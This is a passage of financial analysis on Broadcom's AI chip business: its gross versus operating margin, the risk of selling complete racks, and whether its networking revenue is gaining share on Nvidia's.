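That forecast is slightly at odds with a rise in networking's share, which should increase the chip margin. More expensive memory could explain the forecast, or Broadcom may have been cautious, as it was in the third quarter, when the margin came in one percentage point above its forecast.

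Tan has told analysts to stop focusing on gross margin and look at operating margin, which also accounts for research and other running costs. He has a point, because the chip business spent $1.2 billion on these costs in each of the second and third quarters, even though its revenue rose by 39%. Its operating margin slipped only from 62% to 61%.

Selling complete racks would be a greater threat to the margin. In December 2025, Tan described the Anthropic order as a "system sale", and Rasgon asked whether gross margin could fall below 70%. By June, Tan was insisting that Broadcom sold "all chips" and no racks. Selling racks would also add revenue from other companies' parts, which would reduce networking's share of AI revenue even if networking sales did not fall.

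### Is Broadcom gaining share?

In March, Tan said Broadcom was "clearly gaining share in networking". Its networking revenue had grown 60% in a year, but if the rest of the industry's spending on networks was growing faster, Broadcom was losing share.

The evidence has since become stronger. By the estimates above, networking revenue was 2.4 times its year-earlier level in the second quarter and 2.5 times in the third, and Broadcom expected it to triple in the fourth.

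Nvidia is the most important competitor for comparison, and its latest quarter ended about a week before Broadcom's. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier, but that figure includes GPUs as well as networking. Broadcom gained on Nvidia if it met its forecast and Nvidia's networking revenue also grew by about 110%, but not if Nvidia's networking revenue tripled too.

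Even then, Broadcom would probably have less networking revenue than Nvidia. Its estimated $6.9 billion of networking revenue equals 6% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. In Creative Strategies' figures, networking is 14% of spending on AI equipment. The same share of Nvidia's data centre revenue would be about $15 billion, more than twice Broadcom's networking revenue. The $15 billion is an illustration, not a figure from Nvidia, but Broadcom would be ahead only if networking were an unusually small part of Nvidia's business.

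Revenue also understates how much of the world's AI traffic passes through Broadcom's chips. Nvidia sells finished switches and complete racks, while Broadcom mostly sells only the chips inside switches, so the two could report very different networking revenue even with the same number of switch chips in use.

Market researchers' figures for finished equipment have the same problem. Dell'Oro counts sales of the switches that connect accelerators, so a Tomahawk chip inside an Arista switch counts toward Arista's sales. These figures can show whether Ethernet is winning customers from InfiniBand or Arista is growing faster than Nvidia, both of which would benefit Broadcom, but not whether Broadcom is winning orders from Marvell or Cisco, which requires counting the chips inside.

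Broadcom's networking revenue also comes from several markets. It could gain share in lasers, where it is expanding its factories faster than the industry, while losing some in switch chips as customers add second suppliers. Tan's claim is plausible for networking as a whole in the second half of 2026, but Broadcom hasn't published the figures needed to check it for each product.
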